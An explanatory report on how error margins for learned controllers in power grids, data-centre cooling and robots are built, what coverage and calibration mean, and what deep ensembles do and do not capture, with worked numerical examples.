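# Uncertainty estimates for learned controllers: how they are made, what they guarantee, and how operators should use them

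## Learned controllers, operators and the meaning of an error margin

A learned controller is a neural network that proposes or takes control actions for a physical system, such as a power grid, a cooling plant, a fusion device or a robot. Engineers fit it to recorded data or train it in a simulator, whereas older controllers follow rules written by people. Often a person, called the operator, stays responsible for the system and decides whether to carry out each of the controller's suggestions, called proposals.

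A controller's proposal usually comes with a number, such as a predicted temperature or load on a power line, and the operator wants to know how wrong that number could be. An error margin is a range around the number, together with a claim about how often the true value falls inside such ranges. Making that claim true is hard, even when the controller performs very well.

### Three ways to build one

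The most direct way to train a controller is imitation. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, and fit a network to reproduce the action from the situation. The teacher can be a person or an optimiser, a program that finds a good action by solving equations. La Javaness' *The Evolution of Grid Operations* describes how the company trained a network on expert operators' decisions for a 2023 challenge that the French grid operator RTE helped to launch. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, covers networks that learn from an optimiser's outputs and then predict good grid configurations without solving the equations again. This makes them fast, but an imitator's training data covers only the situations its teacher handled.

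In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error instead of from a teacher, nearly always in a simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the standard form. At each time step the neural network observes a state *s* (line loads, generator outputs), picks an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. Its policy, written π(*a*|*s*), is the probability of choosing *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is usually just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

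A controller can also look ahead by trying many candidate actions and keeping the best, using a network to predict what would follow from each action or how good the resulting state would be. Such controllers are usually modeled on AlphaZero, a board-game program. In grid research, a physics simulator often computes the next state, and the network only guides the search.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several of these designs on a simulated grid with 14 substations. They scored each controller by the share of 8,064 time steps, about four weeks, for which it kept the grid running. Taking no action scored 10.5%. A controller trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning scored 51%, a heavily tuned reinforcement-learning policy 92%, and the best search-based controller 98%. A version of the search without learned guidance scored about 90%,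 which suggests that much of the search-based controllers' performance came from the simulator and looking ahead.

These are averages over whole scenarios, which limits their use in a control room, because a controller that survives 98% of a simulated month can still propose a bad switching action at any point.

### The operator's position

van der Sar and colleagues list three things that a grid operator must always do: keep every line within its thermal limit, keep voltages in a safe range, and keep generation equal to consumption. Nobody can steer power down a chosen line. If one line disconnects, its power spreads over the others and may overload them. An operator facing an overload can pay generators to change their output, known as redispatching, or can reroute the flow by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. Switching costs almost nothing, but the options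 multiply fast. Even the 14-substation test grid offers 405 single actions.

So operators rely on experience and simulation. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes them exploring solutions mostly by hand, then validating their choice in a simulation tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same routine. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos asked operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, to think aloud as they worked. As real time approached, forecasts became more certain but time pressure rose, so operators had the best information when they had the least time to check anything.

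Suppose a learned controller proposes a switching action and predicts that the most loaded line will then carry 88% of its limit. The operator can approve the proposal, check it by running the same switch in a physics simulator, or reject it and use a fallback such as redispatching. The choice depends on whether 12 points of headroom is enough, which the operator cannot tell from the 88% prediction alone. Checking can also introduce error. NESO reports that the fast linear approximation of power flow is typically within 1–2% of the full calculation, but that its errors can reach about 25%, which would exceed the headroom.

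### How far the tools have reached

Learned controllers are used less in practice than the simulated results might suggest. In the United States, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning at the Texas grid operator, a forecasting tool and a detector of odd market prices. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports a similar pattern across utilities, with AI used for forecasting and maintenance planning but held back from broader use because nobody can audit its outputs. Khan (2026), strategy chief of the American grid operator PJM, ruled out "autonomous operation of the grid" as a topic of discussion in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*.

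NESO counts partly developed, working versions of tools that recommend switching actions at 13 transmission operators. In most cases a support team runs the tool and advises the control room, and only a handful of operators are trying machine learning. Koster and colleagues call TenneT's GridOptions one of the first AI-based tools in a grid control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it screens configurations with fast approximate calculations, narrows them to some 20 to 30 plans for the day, reruns those in TenneT's usual simulator and leaves the choice to the operator. It uses calculation and search, with no neural network, so it is AI in a loose sense but not a learned controller.

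Two cases go further. Since 2025, the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid has let a tool activate balancing power automatically, while operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid calls the tool artificial intelligence but does not specify the kind of model. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a reinforcement-learning prototype in the control centre of a utility in Jiangsu, China. The prototype exchanged data with the utility's energy management system every five minutes and produced voltage-control actions in under 20 milliseconds.

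Developers are beginning to package uncertainty estimates with learned agents. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presented a European assistant that combines reinforcement-learning agents with modules for predicting their failures and modelling uncertainty, and planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports its public release. Leyli-abadi and colleagues review an older proposal in which an assistant alerts the operator in advance whenever its confidence in its own action is low. This design is sensible if the confidence estimate is reliable.

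### One number, no margin

A network gives no such confidence on its own. Its layers take numbers describing the grid, multiply and add them in a fixed sequence, and output 88. The steps are the same whether the training data held ten thousand afternoons like this one or none.

More data would not fix this. Engineers commonly train a predictor to minimise squared error, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the outcomes for a given input, so even an ideal network would output only that average. Suppose the line's loading averages 88% on two kinds of afternoon, with a standard deviation of 2 points on one and 10 points on the other. The network outputs 88 for both. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the line practically never exceeds its limit on the steadier afternoons, but exceeds it about 11.5% of the time on the others.

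Networks that choose among options give each option a score that looks like a confidence level. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons for distrusting these scores. First, networks are trained more for accurate answers than for well-calibrated probabilities, so an answer scored 99.9% may be no more reliable than one scored 95%. Second, the scores must add up to one across the available options, so the network cannot express "none of the above". Reinforcement-learning policies have a further problem. π(*a*|*s*) is only the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, so a policy that always picks the same wrong switch gives that switch a probability of 1.

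The 88% can be wrong for two reasons. Noise uncertainty (aleatoric) is randomness in the outcome that more training data would not remove. For example, a cloud may or may not cross a solar park just after the switch, and the loading comes out at 84% or at 93%. Model uncertainty (epistemic) comes from not knowing the right model. Suppose a neighbouring line is out for maintenance and the training data hold only three such afternoons. Many networks would fit those three equally well but disagree about today, and data from more such afternoons would narrow the disagreement. The border between the two kinds depends on the network's inputs, since adding a sky camera would make part of the cloud's effect learnable. The distinction matters to the operator because a simulator check helps a great deal with model uncertainty but does not help with noise uncertainty.

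Model uncertainty grows fastest outside the training conditions, the range of situations that the training data represent. Prediction beyond that range is extrapolation. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then meets snow in Boston. Extrapolation can also be much harder to notice. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real plant. In simulation, the learned controller cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 for the rules, and its security-of-supply score, measured in degrees of deviation (lower is better), was 0.9 against 1.1. On the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its supply score worsened to 3.5 degrees while the rules stayed at 1.1. Three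 days is a short trial, and the cost gap could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a supply deviation three times that of the rules, particularly since the simulator was calibrated.

An error margin's coverage is the fraction of cases in which its range contains the true value. A method is calibrated when its actual coverage equals its stated coverage. In Rudner and Toner's weather example, a 95% range for the day's highest temperature should contain the true value in 95 out of 100 similar forecasts. Probabilities can also be calibrated. If a classifier gives each of a group of retina scans an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of those scans should turn out to show disease.

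High coverage is easy to achieve with wide ranges. A range from 0% to 300% of the line's limit would almost always contain the true loading, but it would be useless. Coverage is also an average, so it can be high overall and low in some conditions. Suppose one hour in ten is stormy, and the ranges contain the true loading in every calm hour but in only half of the stormy ones. Coverage over all hours, called marginal coverage, is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, which matches the stated level. Coverage within the stormy hours, an instance of conditional coverage, is 50%, and those are the hours when the operator most needs the margin.

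### Three ranges that look alike

A range labelled "95%" can mean any of three things. In the invented example, operators have made this switch sixteen times in similar conditions, and the loading afterwards averaged 88%. Individual results follow a bell curve around their long-run average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, assumed known for simplicity.

A confidence interval estimates a fixed unknown quantity, here the long-run average loading after this switch, not the loading on any single afternoon. An average of sixteen results has a standard error of 4/√16 = 1 point, so the 95% interval is 88 ± 1.96, or about 86% to 90%. The 95% means that if operators repeatedly collected sixteen new results, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true average.

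A prediction interval gives a range for a single outcome, such as this afternoon's loading. It includes the scatter of single results as well as the uncertainty about the average. Together these give √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 points and a 95% range of about 80% to 96%, four times as wide as the confidence interval from the same data. With 1,600 past cases instead of sixteen, the confidence interval would shrink to ± 0.2 points, but the prediction interval would stay near ± 7.8, because more data reduces the uncertainty about the average but not the scatter of single results.

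A Bayesian credible interval expresses a belief. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed before seeing the data, and updates it. Suppose an engineer's design study had suggested a long-run average of 92%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. That prior is as precise as the sixteen results, so the updated belief is centred at 90%, halfway between the prior's 92% and the results' average of 88%, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 88.6% to 91.4%. A colleague with no strong prior view would get an interval close to 86% to 90%, and both calculations would be correct. Using a prior lets them say "there is a 95% probability that the average lies in this range", which is how many people misread a confidence interval.

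Bayesian methods can also give a range for a single outcome, and the engineer's would run from about 82% to 98%. Against a limit of 100%, the confidence interval appears to leave a margin of ten points, the prediction interval leaves four, and the engineer's range for this afternoon leaves two. Only the ranges for a single outcome bear on whether the line overloads today. A display reading "88% ± 2" could show a correct confidence interval and still mislead the person who has to decide about the next half hour.

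## Choosing what the margin describes: the action, its consequence or the success rate

Before calculating a margin for the switching proposal, someone has to choose whether it will describe the action itself, the line loading that follows, or the controller's success rate over many proposals. The label "95%" means something different in each case. For the action, it means that the teacher's choice would lie inside the range in 95% of similar situations. For the loading, it means that the measured value would lie inside the range in 95% of similar situations. For the success rate, it means that the testing procedure produces a correct bound 95% of the time, and it does not describe this afternoon's proposal in particular.

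### The action

An imitator's training data include the teacher's action for every recorded situation, so the gap between the imitator's action and the teacher's is easy to measure. That gap is also the right thing to measure when the goal is to do what a person wants. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) covers robots that a person steers through simple controls, while a network translates each input into a complicated movement. The method uses recordings from the person who will steer the robot to set a range around each movement that contains the movement the person wanted with a chosen probability. A wide range is a good indication that the network translates this person's inputs badly.

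In a control room, the purpose of matching the teacher is to keep the grid safe. A network that copied an operator's switching decisions perfectly, including the bad ones, would have a very narrow margin on the action, but that margin would be unrelated to line loadings.

Engineers can connect an error in the action to its consequence by designing the teacher, the controller that the network imitates, to tolerate such errors. The teacher is usually model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the system, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) sets the largest action error that the teacher can tolerate. The teacher plans against limits stricter than the real ones, so an error of that size still leaves the system within the real limits. The engineers then check the network's error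 on samples, using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a frequency in a sample is likely to lie from the true frequency. The guarantees in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also hold only if the teacher can withstand errors as large as the network's.

Suppose the action is a change in a generator's output, the network stays within 4 megawatts of its teacher, and each megawatt changes the line's loading by half a percentage point. The network's error can then add up to 2 points to the loading. If the teacher plans to keep the line below 98%, the loading stays below 100%, but if the teacher plans right up to 100%, the same error can overload the line. This reasoning applies only to actions that vary smoothly, not to switching, where choosing the wrong switch isn't a small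 error.

### Two good actions

A margin on the action also fails when a situation has more than one good action. In an experiment from *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target with an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 training demonstrations passed to the left and half to the right. If left is −1 and right is +1, a network trained on squared error learns the average action, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, point out more generally that the average of several valid actions is usually not itself valid.

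Five networks of a more flexible type might each commit to one route, with three proposing left (−1) and two proposing right (+1). Their average is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.98, close to the largest possible value of 1. Anyone reading that spread as uncertainty would stop the robot, although all five proposals would avoid the obstacle. Five networks trained on squared error would have no spread, but they would all propose 0 and hit the obstacle.

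Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, found the first half of this problem in a navigation task with a clockwise and a counter-clockwise path to the goal. Ensemble spread separated familiar places from unfamiliar ones along the paths, but the networks also disagreed at the fork, a place that appeared often in their training data. *Diff-DAgger* instead uses one network that can represent several routes, and asks a human for help when the network's training loss on its proposed action is unusually high compared with its loss on the training data. They trained robots to succeed about half the time, ran 100 episodes per task and compared the requests for help with the actual failures. Across the simulated camera-based tasks, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, was 42.7% higher than with an ensemble of five. Not every task had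 two routes, so handling forks better accounts for only part of the gain.

It is less clear how often such forks occur. Datres and colleagues found few of them in the standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive. They may be common in grids. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) notes that several switching actions are often viable for the same problem, and that existing imitation methods discard the alternatives. In the running example, a switch at either of two substations might bring the most loaded line to 88%. If the networks split evenly between the two, they would seem very uncertain about what to do, even though they agreed on what each switch would achieve. It makes more sense to have every network predict the loading after the same switch, and to measure how much those predictions disagree.

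### The consequence

A margin on the consequence has the advantage of being in the same units as the limit, so the earlier prediction interval of 80% to 96% can be compared directly with 100%. Only a high loading does harm, so a one-sided margin is more suitable. With a standard deviation of 4.1 points around 88%, the loading stays below about 94.8% on 95% of such afternoons and passes 100% on about 0.2% of them.

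The consequence still needs an exact definition. The line that is most loaded now may not be the most loaded after the switch, and the peak may come twenty minutes later. If a display gives each of twenty lines its own one-sided 95% limit, and the errors are independent, at least one line will exceed its limit 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An operator who wants to know whether anything will overload needs one margin on the highest loading of any line during the whole period.

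Describing the consequence also requires predicting the result of an action that nobody has taken yet. Google made the best-documented industrial attempt at this in its cooling systems.

### Google's cooling systems, 2016 to 2022

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other equipment. Engineers trained an ensemble, a group of networks fitted to the same task, on historical sensor data to predict the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. They trained two more ensembles to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, and used them to check whether a recommended action would break an operating limit. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out by hand.

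That became too much work for them, and by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that every five minutes it calculated its confidence that each possible action was good and removed those with low confidence. The chosen action was then checked against two sets of safety limits, one in the cloud and one at the site, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. Average energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The post gives no formula, and "good" could refer to energy, temperature or both.

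The formula came in 2022, from two other buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a core algorithm similar to the data-centre one on a university cooling plant and a mixed-use commercial building. For each candidate action, an ensemble predicts the highest or lowest value that each limited quantity will reach over a fixed period ahead. Where the limit is an upper one, *u*, the controller keeps the action only if

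μ + ασ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ is its spread and α sets the degree of caution. Take an invented water-temperature limit of 10 °C, with α = 2. An action with μ = 9.2 and σ = 0.3 gives 9.8 and stays. An action with μ = 9.0 and σ = 0.6 gives 10.2 and goes, although its predicted temperature is lower. The sum is a cautious estimate. It becomes a 95% limit only if someone calibrates α against measured outcomes.

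The controller alternated days with the conventional one for three months at each site. It used 9% and 13% less energy and kept within limits about as well. But Luo and colleagues say the rule protects the limits only "if the prediction model is correct", and for a while it was not. The conventional controller follows fixed rules, so many of the actions in its historical data never changed. A network could predict that data well from weather and building load alone, and the team found that predictions often did not respond to the action. This is a serious failure for a margin on the consequence, because networks whose predictions don't depend on the action would give every candidate the same prediction and could still agree closely with each other.

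The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. Ordinary prediction error had not revealed it. They then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the conventional controller had supplied about ten times as much. Lazic, Lu and colleagues had met the same problem with a simpler linear model on a Google server floor, described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Under comparable conditions, cooling cost about 7% more with a model fitted to a week of routine data than with one fitted to three hours of deliberate random variation, and temperature and pressure were less steady.

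Luo and colleagues also found that strict limits can rule out every candidate. This happened at some time steps with their 59 constraints on actions and 24 on predicted measurements. They worked with the building's managers to find which constraints conflicted, and relaxed those.

Later assessments are cautious about generalising the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the 2022 work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40% figure from 2016 the industry's best-known benchmark but warns that operators may learn little about their own sites from reported savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from a more recent reinforcement-learning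 deployment in a working data centre. These figures all concern energy and do not measure how often the true temperature stayed inside the predicted margin.

### The success rate

For controllers whose software the buyer cannot inspect, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose running many trials and counting the failures. A trial fails if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety allowance. Without the first condition, a controller that ended every run immediately would pass every trial.

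Suppose *k* of *N* independent trials fail. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* trials out of *N*. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − *p*)ᴺ = δ and *p* = 1 − δ^(1/*N*). For 300 trials without a failure, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%, or about 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. As with a confidence interval, the 95% refers to repeated tests, not to any single bound.

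The familiar formula based on a bell curve estimates the margin's width from the observed failure rate, so a test with zero failures produces a margin of zero width and the controller appears perfect. The exact bound avoids this, but *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) calls it loose, meaning that it can require more trials than necessary. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that no method can improve on the one-sided version without adding randomness of its own. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), using a different approximation called the Wilson interval, shows that even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

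The trials must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive proposals at five-minute intervals cover 25 hours, with one day's weather and one maintenance plan. If the 300 came from ten days, and proposals on the same day always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only ten independent trials and the bound would be 26%. Even a low failure rate per proposal can make a failure likely over a whole day. A controller that proposes an action every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, so with a 1% failure rate per proposal and independent failures, it would get through only about one day in eighteen without failing. Engineers who need a guarantee for a whole run have to treat each run as one trial or use methods built for that purpose.

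Even a perfectly conducted test does not give the probability that the particular proposal on the screen will fail. Suppose a neighbouring line is out of service on one afternoon in 200, and the controller always fails on those afternoons and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.5%, which is below the 1% bound. A test on 300 randomly chosen afternoons has about a 22% chance of including no outages. Yet when the line is out, the proposal is certain to be wrong. The bound is still correct because, like marginal coverage, it describes an average over all afternoons.

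That average also applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, note that statistical guarantees on controllers usually assume one fixed distribution of starting conditions, which real use may not follow. If maintenance season makes the outage ten times as frequent, the same controller fails on 5% of afternoons. GS and colleagues address this by repeating the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise, then reporting the levels at which the bound stays acceptable. This helps a buyer decide where to use a controller, but an operator judging a proposal still needs a margin on the loading.

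| Quantity with the margin | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action: which switch to use | How close is the proposal to what the teacher would have done? | Is the action safe, and would a different one be just as good? |
| Consequence: the highest line loading after the switch | Will the loading stay under its limit this afternoon? | Has the predictor learned what this switch does in conditions like today's? |
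| Success rate: failures over many trials | How often does the controller fail in situations like those in the test? | Is this proposal one of the failures? |

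## Estimating model uncertainty with ensembles

The most widely used way to set the width of a margin on the line's loading is to train an ensemble of models and compare their predictions for the same switch. The more the predictions differ, the higher the estimate of model uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces the idea of combining networks to a 1990 finding by Hansen and Salamon that committees of networks outperform their individual members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) turned the idea into a method for producing error margins in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and most later work starts from their method.

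### The procedure

In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each network outputs two numbers instead of one: a mean μ and a variance σ², which is its estimate of the noise for that particular input. Nobody has to label the noise in the training data. Instead of minimising squared error, the engineers minimise the following loss over past cases, where *y* is the measured loading:

½ log σ² + (*y* − μ)² / 2σ².

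The right-hand term penalises a miss, but less when σ² is large. The left-hand term increases with σ². Suppose a network predicts 88 and the line reaches 94, so the squared error is 36. With σ² = 4, the loss is 0.69 + 4.5 = 5.19. With σ² = 36, it is 1.79 + 0.5 = 2.29. Over a group of similar cases, the σ² that minimises the loss is the average squared error, so the network learns how large its misses usually are.

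The full procedure has four steps:

1. Set up *M* networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights. The recommended default is *M* = 5.
2. Train each one separately on the whole dataset, in a different random order, with the loss above.
3. For a new case, run all *M* networks and collect their means μ₁ … μ_M and noise variances σ₁² … σ_M².
4. Take the average of the means, μ̄, as the prediction, and calculate its variance as

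total variance = (1/*M*) Σ σₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The total variance is the average of the members' noise variances plus the variance of their means. If you pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its bell curve, the outcome varies both because each curve has a width and because the curves have different centres. The average variance of the curves estimates noise uncertainty, and the scatter of their centres, called the ensemble spread, estimates model uncertainty. The formula is exact for this mixture of curves, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then approximate the mixture as one bell curve, which makes the ranges easy to calculate.

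Many engineers leave out the noise output and use only the spread of ordinary networks' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and got worse uncertainty estimates than with networks that learned the variance.

### Five members, one switch

Five networks predict the loading of the most loaded line after the proposed switch: 84, 86, 87, 89 and 94. Their mean is 88, and the deviations from it are −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6. The squared deviations add up to 58, so the variance of the means is 58/5 = 11.6.

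The same networks estimate noise variances of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6, which average 4, giving a standard deviation of 2 points. This is less than the 4-point scatter of the sixteen past switches because the networks' inputs, such as weather and demand, explain part of that scatter. The total variance is 4 + 11.6 = 15.6, so the standard deviation is 3.95 points. The usual 95% range, 88 ± 1.96 × 3.95, runs from 80.3% to 95.7% of the line's limit.

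This range is probably too narrow, because five numbers give only a rough idea of how much such networks vary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimated standard deviation as about 1/√(2(*M* − 1)) of its value, which is 35% for five members. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.776 for five values. The range becomes 88 ± 11, or about 77% to 99%. The same five predictions now give about a 1.9% chance of passing 100%, up from about 0.1%.

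The t multiplier is a rule of thumb here, because it is exact only for independent draws from one normal distribution, and trained networks need not behave like that. Many statisticians would divide 58 by four instead of five when estimating a variance from five values, and that alone moves the top of the range to 99.9%. The member that predicted 94 contributes 36 of the 58. A different random start could have changed its prediction, and the other four members alone give a normal range of 81.2% to 91.8%. Operators should therefore give little weight to a point or two of headroom when the margin comes from five members.

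To get a margin on the highest loading of any line, engineers should have each member predict all the lines, take the highest loading from each member, and then calculate the spread. Separate margins for each line would miss the tendency of neighbouring lines' errors to move together. Tangsali and colleagues measured a similar effect with networks that predicted pressure and friction over the surface of a car, which they added up to get its drag. The standard deviation of the drag was 15 to 22 times larger when they calculated the drag separately for each member than when they combined the margins at each point as if the errors were independent.

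### Choosing the members

Five members give most of the gain in accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Estimating the width of the margin precisely takes more members. By the formula above, the standard error of the spread is still 24% with ten members and 16% with twenty, and reducing it to 10% takes 51. With ten members and the same total variance, the t multiplier falls to 2.262 and the range in the example narrows to about 79% to 97%.

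Engineers can also try to make the members differ more. In bootstrap resampling, each network gets its own training set, drawn at random from the original with replacement. Some cases are repeated and others left out, so each set contains on average only about 63% of the distinct cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, since networks usually perform better when trained on all the data, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the data gave enough variety. In the grid example, about one bootstrap network in twenty would be trained on none of the three recorded afternoons with the neighbouring line out. Its odd prediction for that condition would fairly reflect how little evidence there is, but it would also be inaccurate and would distort the ensemble's average.

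With randomised prior functions, each ensemble member predicts *f*(*x*) + β*p*(*x*), where *f* is a trained network and *p* is a second network with fixed random weights. Near the training data, *f* learns to cancel out *p*, because the sum has to match the measurements. Far from the data, nothing forces the cancellation, so members with different *p* diverge. This guards against members that agree only because they all extrapolate in the same simple way. Someone has to choose β, which sets how far the members can diverge. Like the engineer's design study in the credible interval, this choice is an opinion that matters most where data are scarce.

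Ensemble members can also share their early layers and split into separate branches near the output, which makes them less varied. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that such sub-ensembles take less computation than full ones and that the depth of the branching point controls their diversity. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a known failure called feature collapse, in which a network's early layers map unfamiliar inputs onto the same internal values as familiar ones. If the shared layers map a line outage onto the same values as a normal afternoon, each branch gives the same output for both, however much the branches differ from one another.

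### The cost at control speed

An ensemble of five takes five training runs, five times the storage and five times the computation for each prediction. For a grid, the extra prediction time is manageable. At 20 milliseconds a run, about the speed of the Jiangsu voltage controller, five members could evaluate all 405 single actions on the 14-substation test grid in about 40 seconds, even running one at a time.

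Large ensembles can be too slow for robots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that a larger ensemble raised the balanced accuracy of its uncertainty signal (a score on which guessing gets 50%) by 5 percentage points but added 162 milliseconds to each step. A robot that needs a new action every 50 milliseconds would miss three. The paper also tested a design meant to need less computation, which compares the policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. When only the part that generates actions was altered, the copy could reuse the rest of the computation. Total time rose by 8%, but balanced accuracy never passed 62%. Altering the large shared part as well gave competitive results but took as long as running an ensemble.

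Late uncertainty estimates can also affect safety. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) describes a controller that reuses its previous forecast when a new one isn't ready, so a slow estimate leaves it acting on old observations. That delay comes from drawing many samples from one model, but running many networks one after another would have the same effect.

If an operator's display shows a well-trained network's prediction with a margin from less-trained copies, the margin describes the copies' uncertainty rather than the network's. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies ensembles of world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. The ensemble's three members trained on about a fifth of the original model's data and took about 5% of its training steps. Their error on held-out data was more than twice the original's, but the ratio ranged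 from 1.6 to 2.8 in some tests, and in another it fell from 1.9 at the first predicted step to about 1 by the fiftieth. Because the ratio varied this much, no fixed correction factor would make the margin accurate for the original model.

### What the spread measures

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ensembles to keep a learning controller within safe limits. It gives the usual reasoning, that members should converge on the same prediction where there are data and diverge where there are none. How well this works outside the training conditions has to be tested, but a more basic question is what the members' disagreement can represent.

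A trained network depends partly on chance. Its random initial weights and the order of its training data change from run to run. The network also depends on which data the engineers happened to collect, and a different year's records would have produced a different one. The members of an ensemble all train on the same records, so the spread of their predictions reflects only the randomness in training.

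Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured how much model uncertainty an ensemble captures, using 1.2 million New York taxi trips and networks that predicted trip duration. They split the records into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each, so the 500 networks differed in both training data and random starts. The variance of their predictions averaged 0.0129 (on a logarithmic scale), of which 0.0096 came from the random starts. An ordinary ensemble trained on one set had a variance of 0.0083, which is most of the variance from random starts and about 64% of the total. A bootstrap ensemble had a variance of 0.0082, so resampling the data captured none of the missing variance.

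Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favourable view from similar facts. They take a frequentist approach, treating uncertainty as variation over repeated data collection and training. They prove that, as data accumulate, a bootstrap estimate converges to a Bayesian measure of model uncertainty, which is how much an observer's uncertainty about the answer would fall if the right network weights became known. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random training, and compare the two on classification tasks.

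The resampling part was smaller than the training part every time, at 11% of its size on CIFAR-10 (a set of 50,000 small photographs), 30% on ImageNet and 37% on news articles. The uncertainty measured by ordinary ensembles was 84% to 98% as large as the training part. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger share of model uncertainty, and suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data.

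The fourth dataset, with only 900 images of skin lesions, is the most relevant to a control room. Its resampling part was 66% as large as its training part. Jain and Bates trained only a small network on top of existing image features here, so the small dataset may not fully explain the result. Still, one would expect a larger resampling part when data are scarce, and three afternoons with a line out are far less data than 900 images. A bigger ensemble trained on those same three afternoons would give a more precise estimate of the variation caused by randomness in training, but it would have no more information about outages.

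### Errors that every member shares

Random differences between the networks do not account for a mistake that they all make in the same direction. The proof by Jain and Bates assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the truth exactly, and that training will approach it with enough data. They acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for deep networks, and Jiménez and colleagues base their argument on what happens when it fails.

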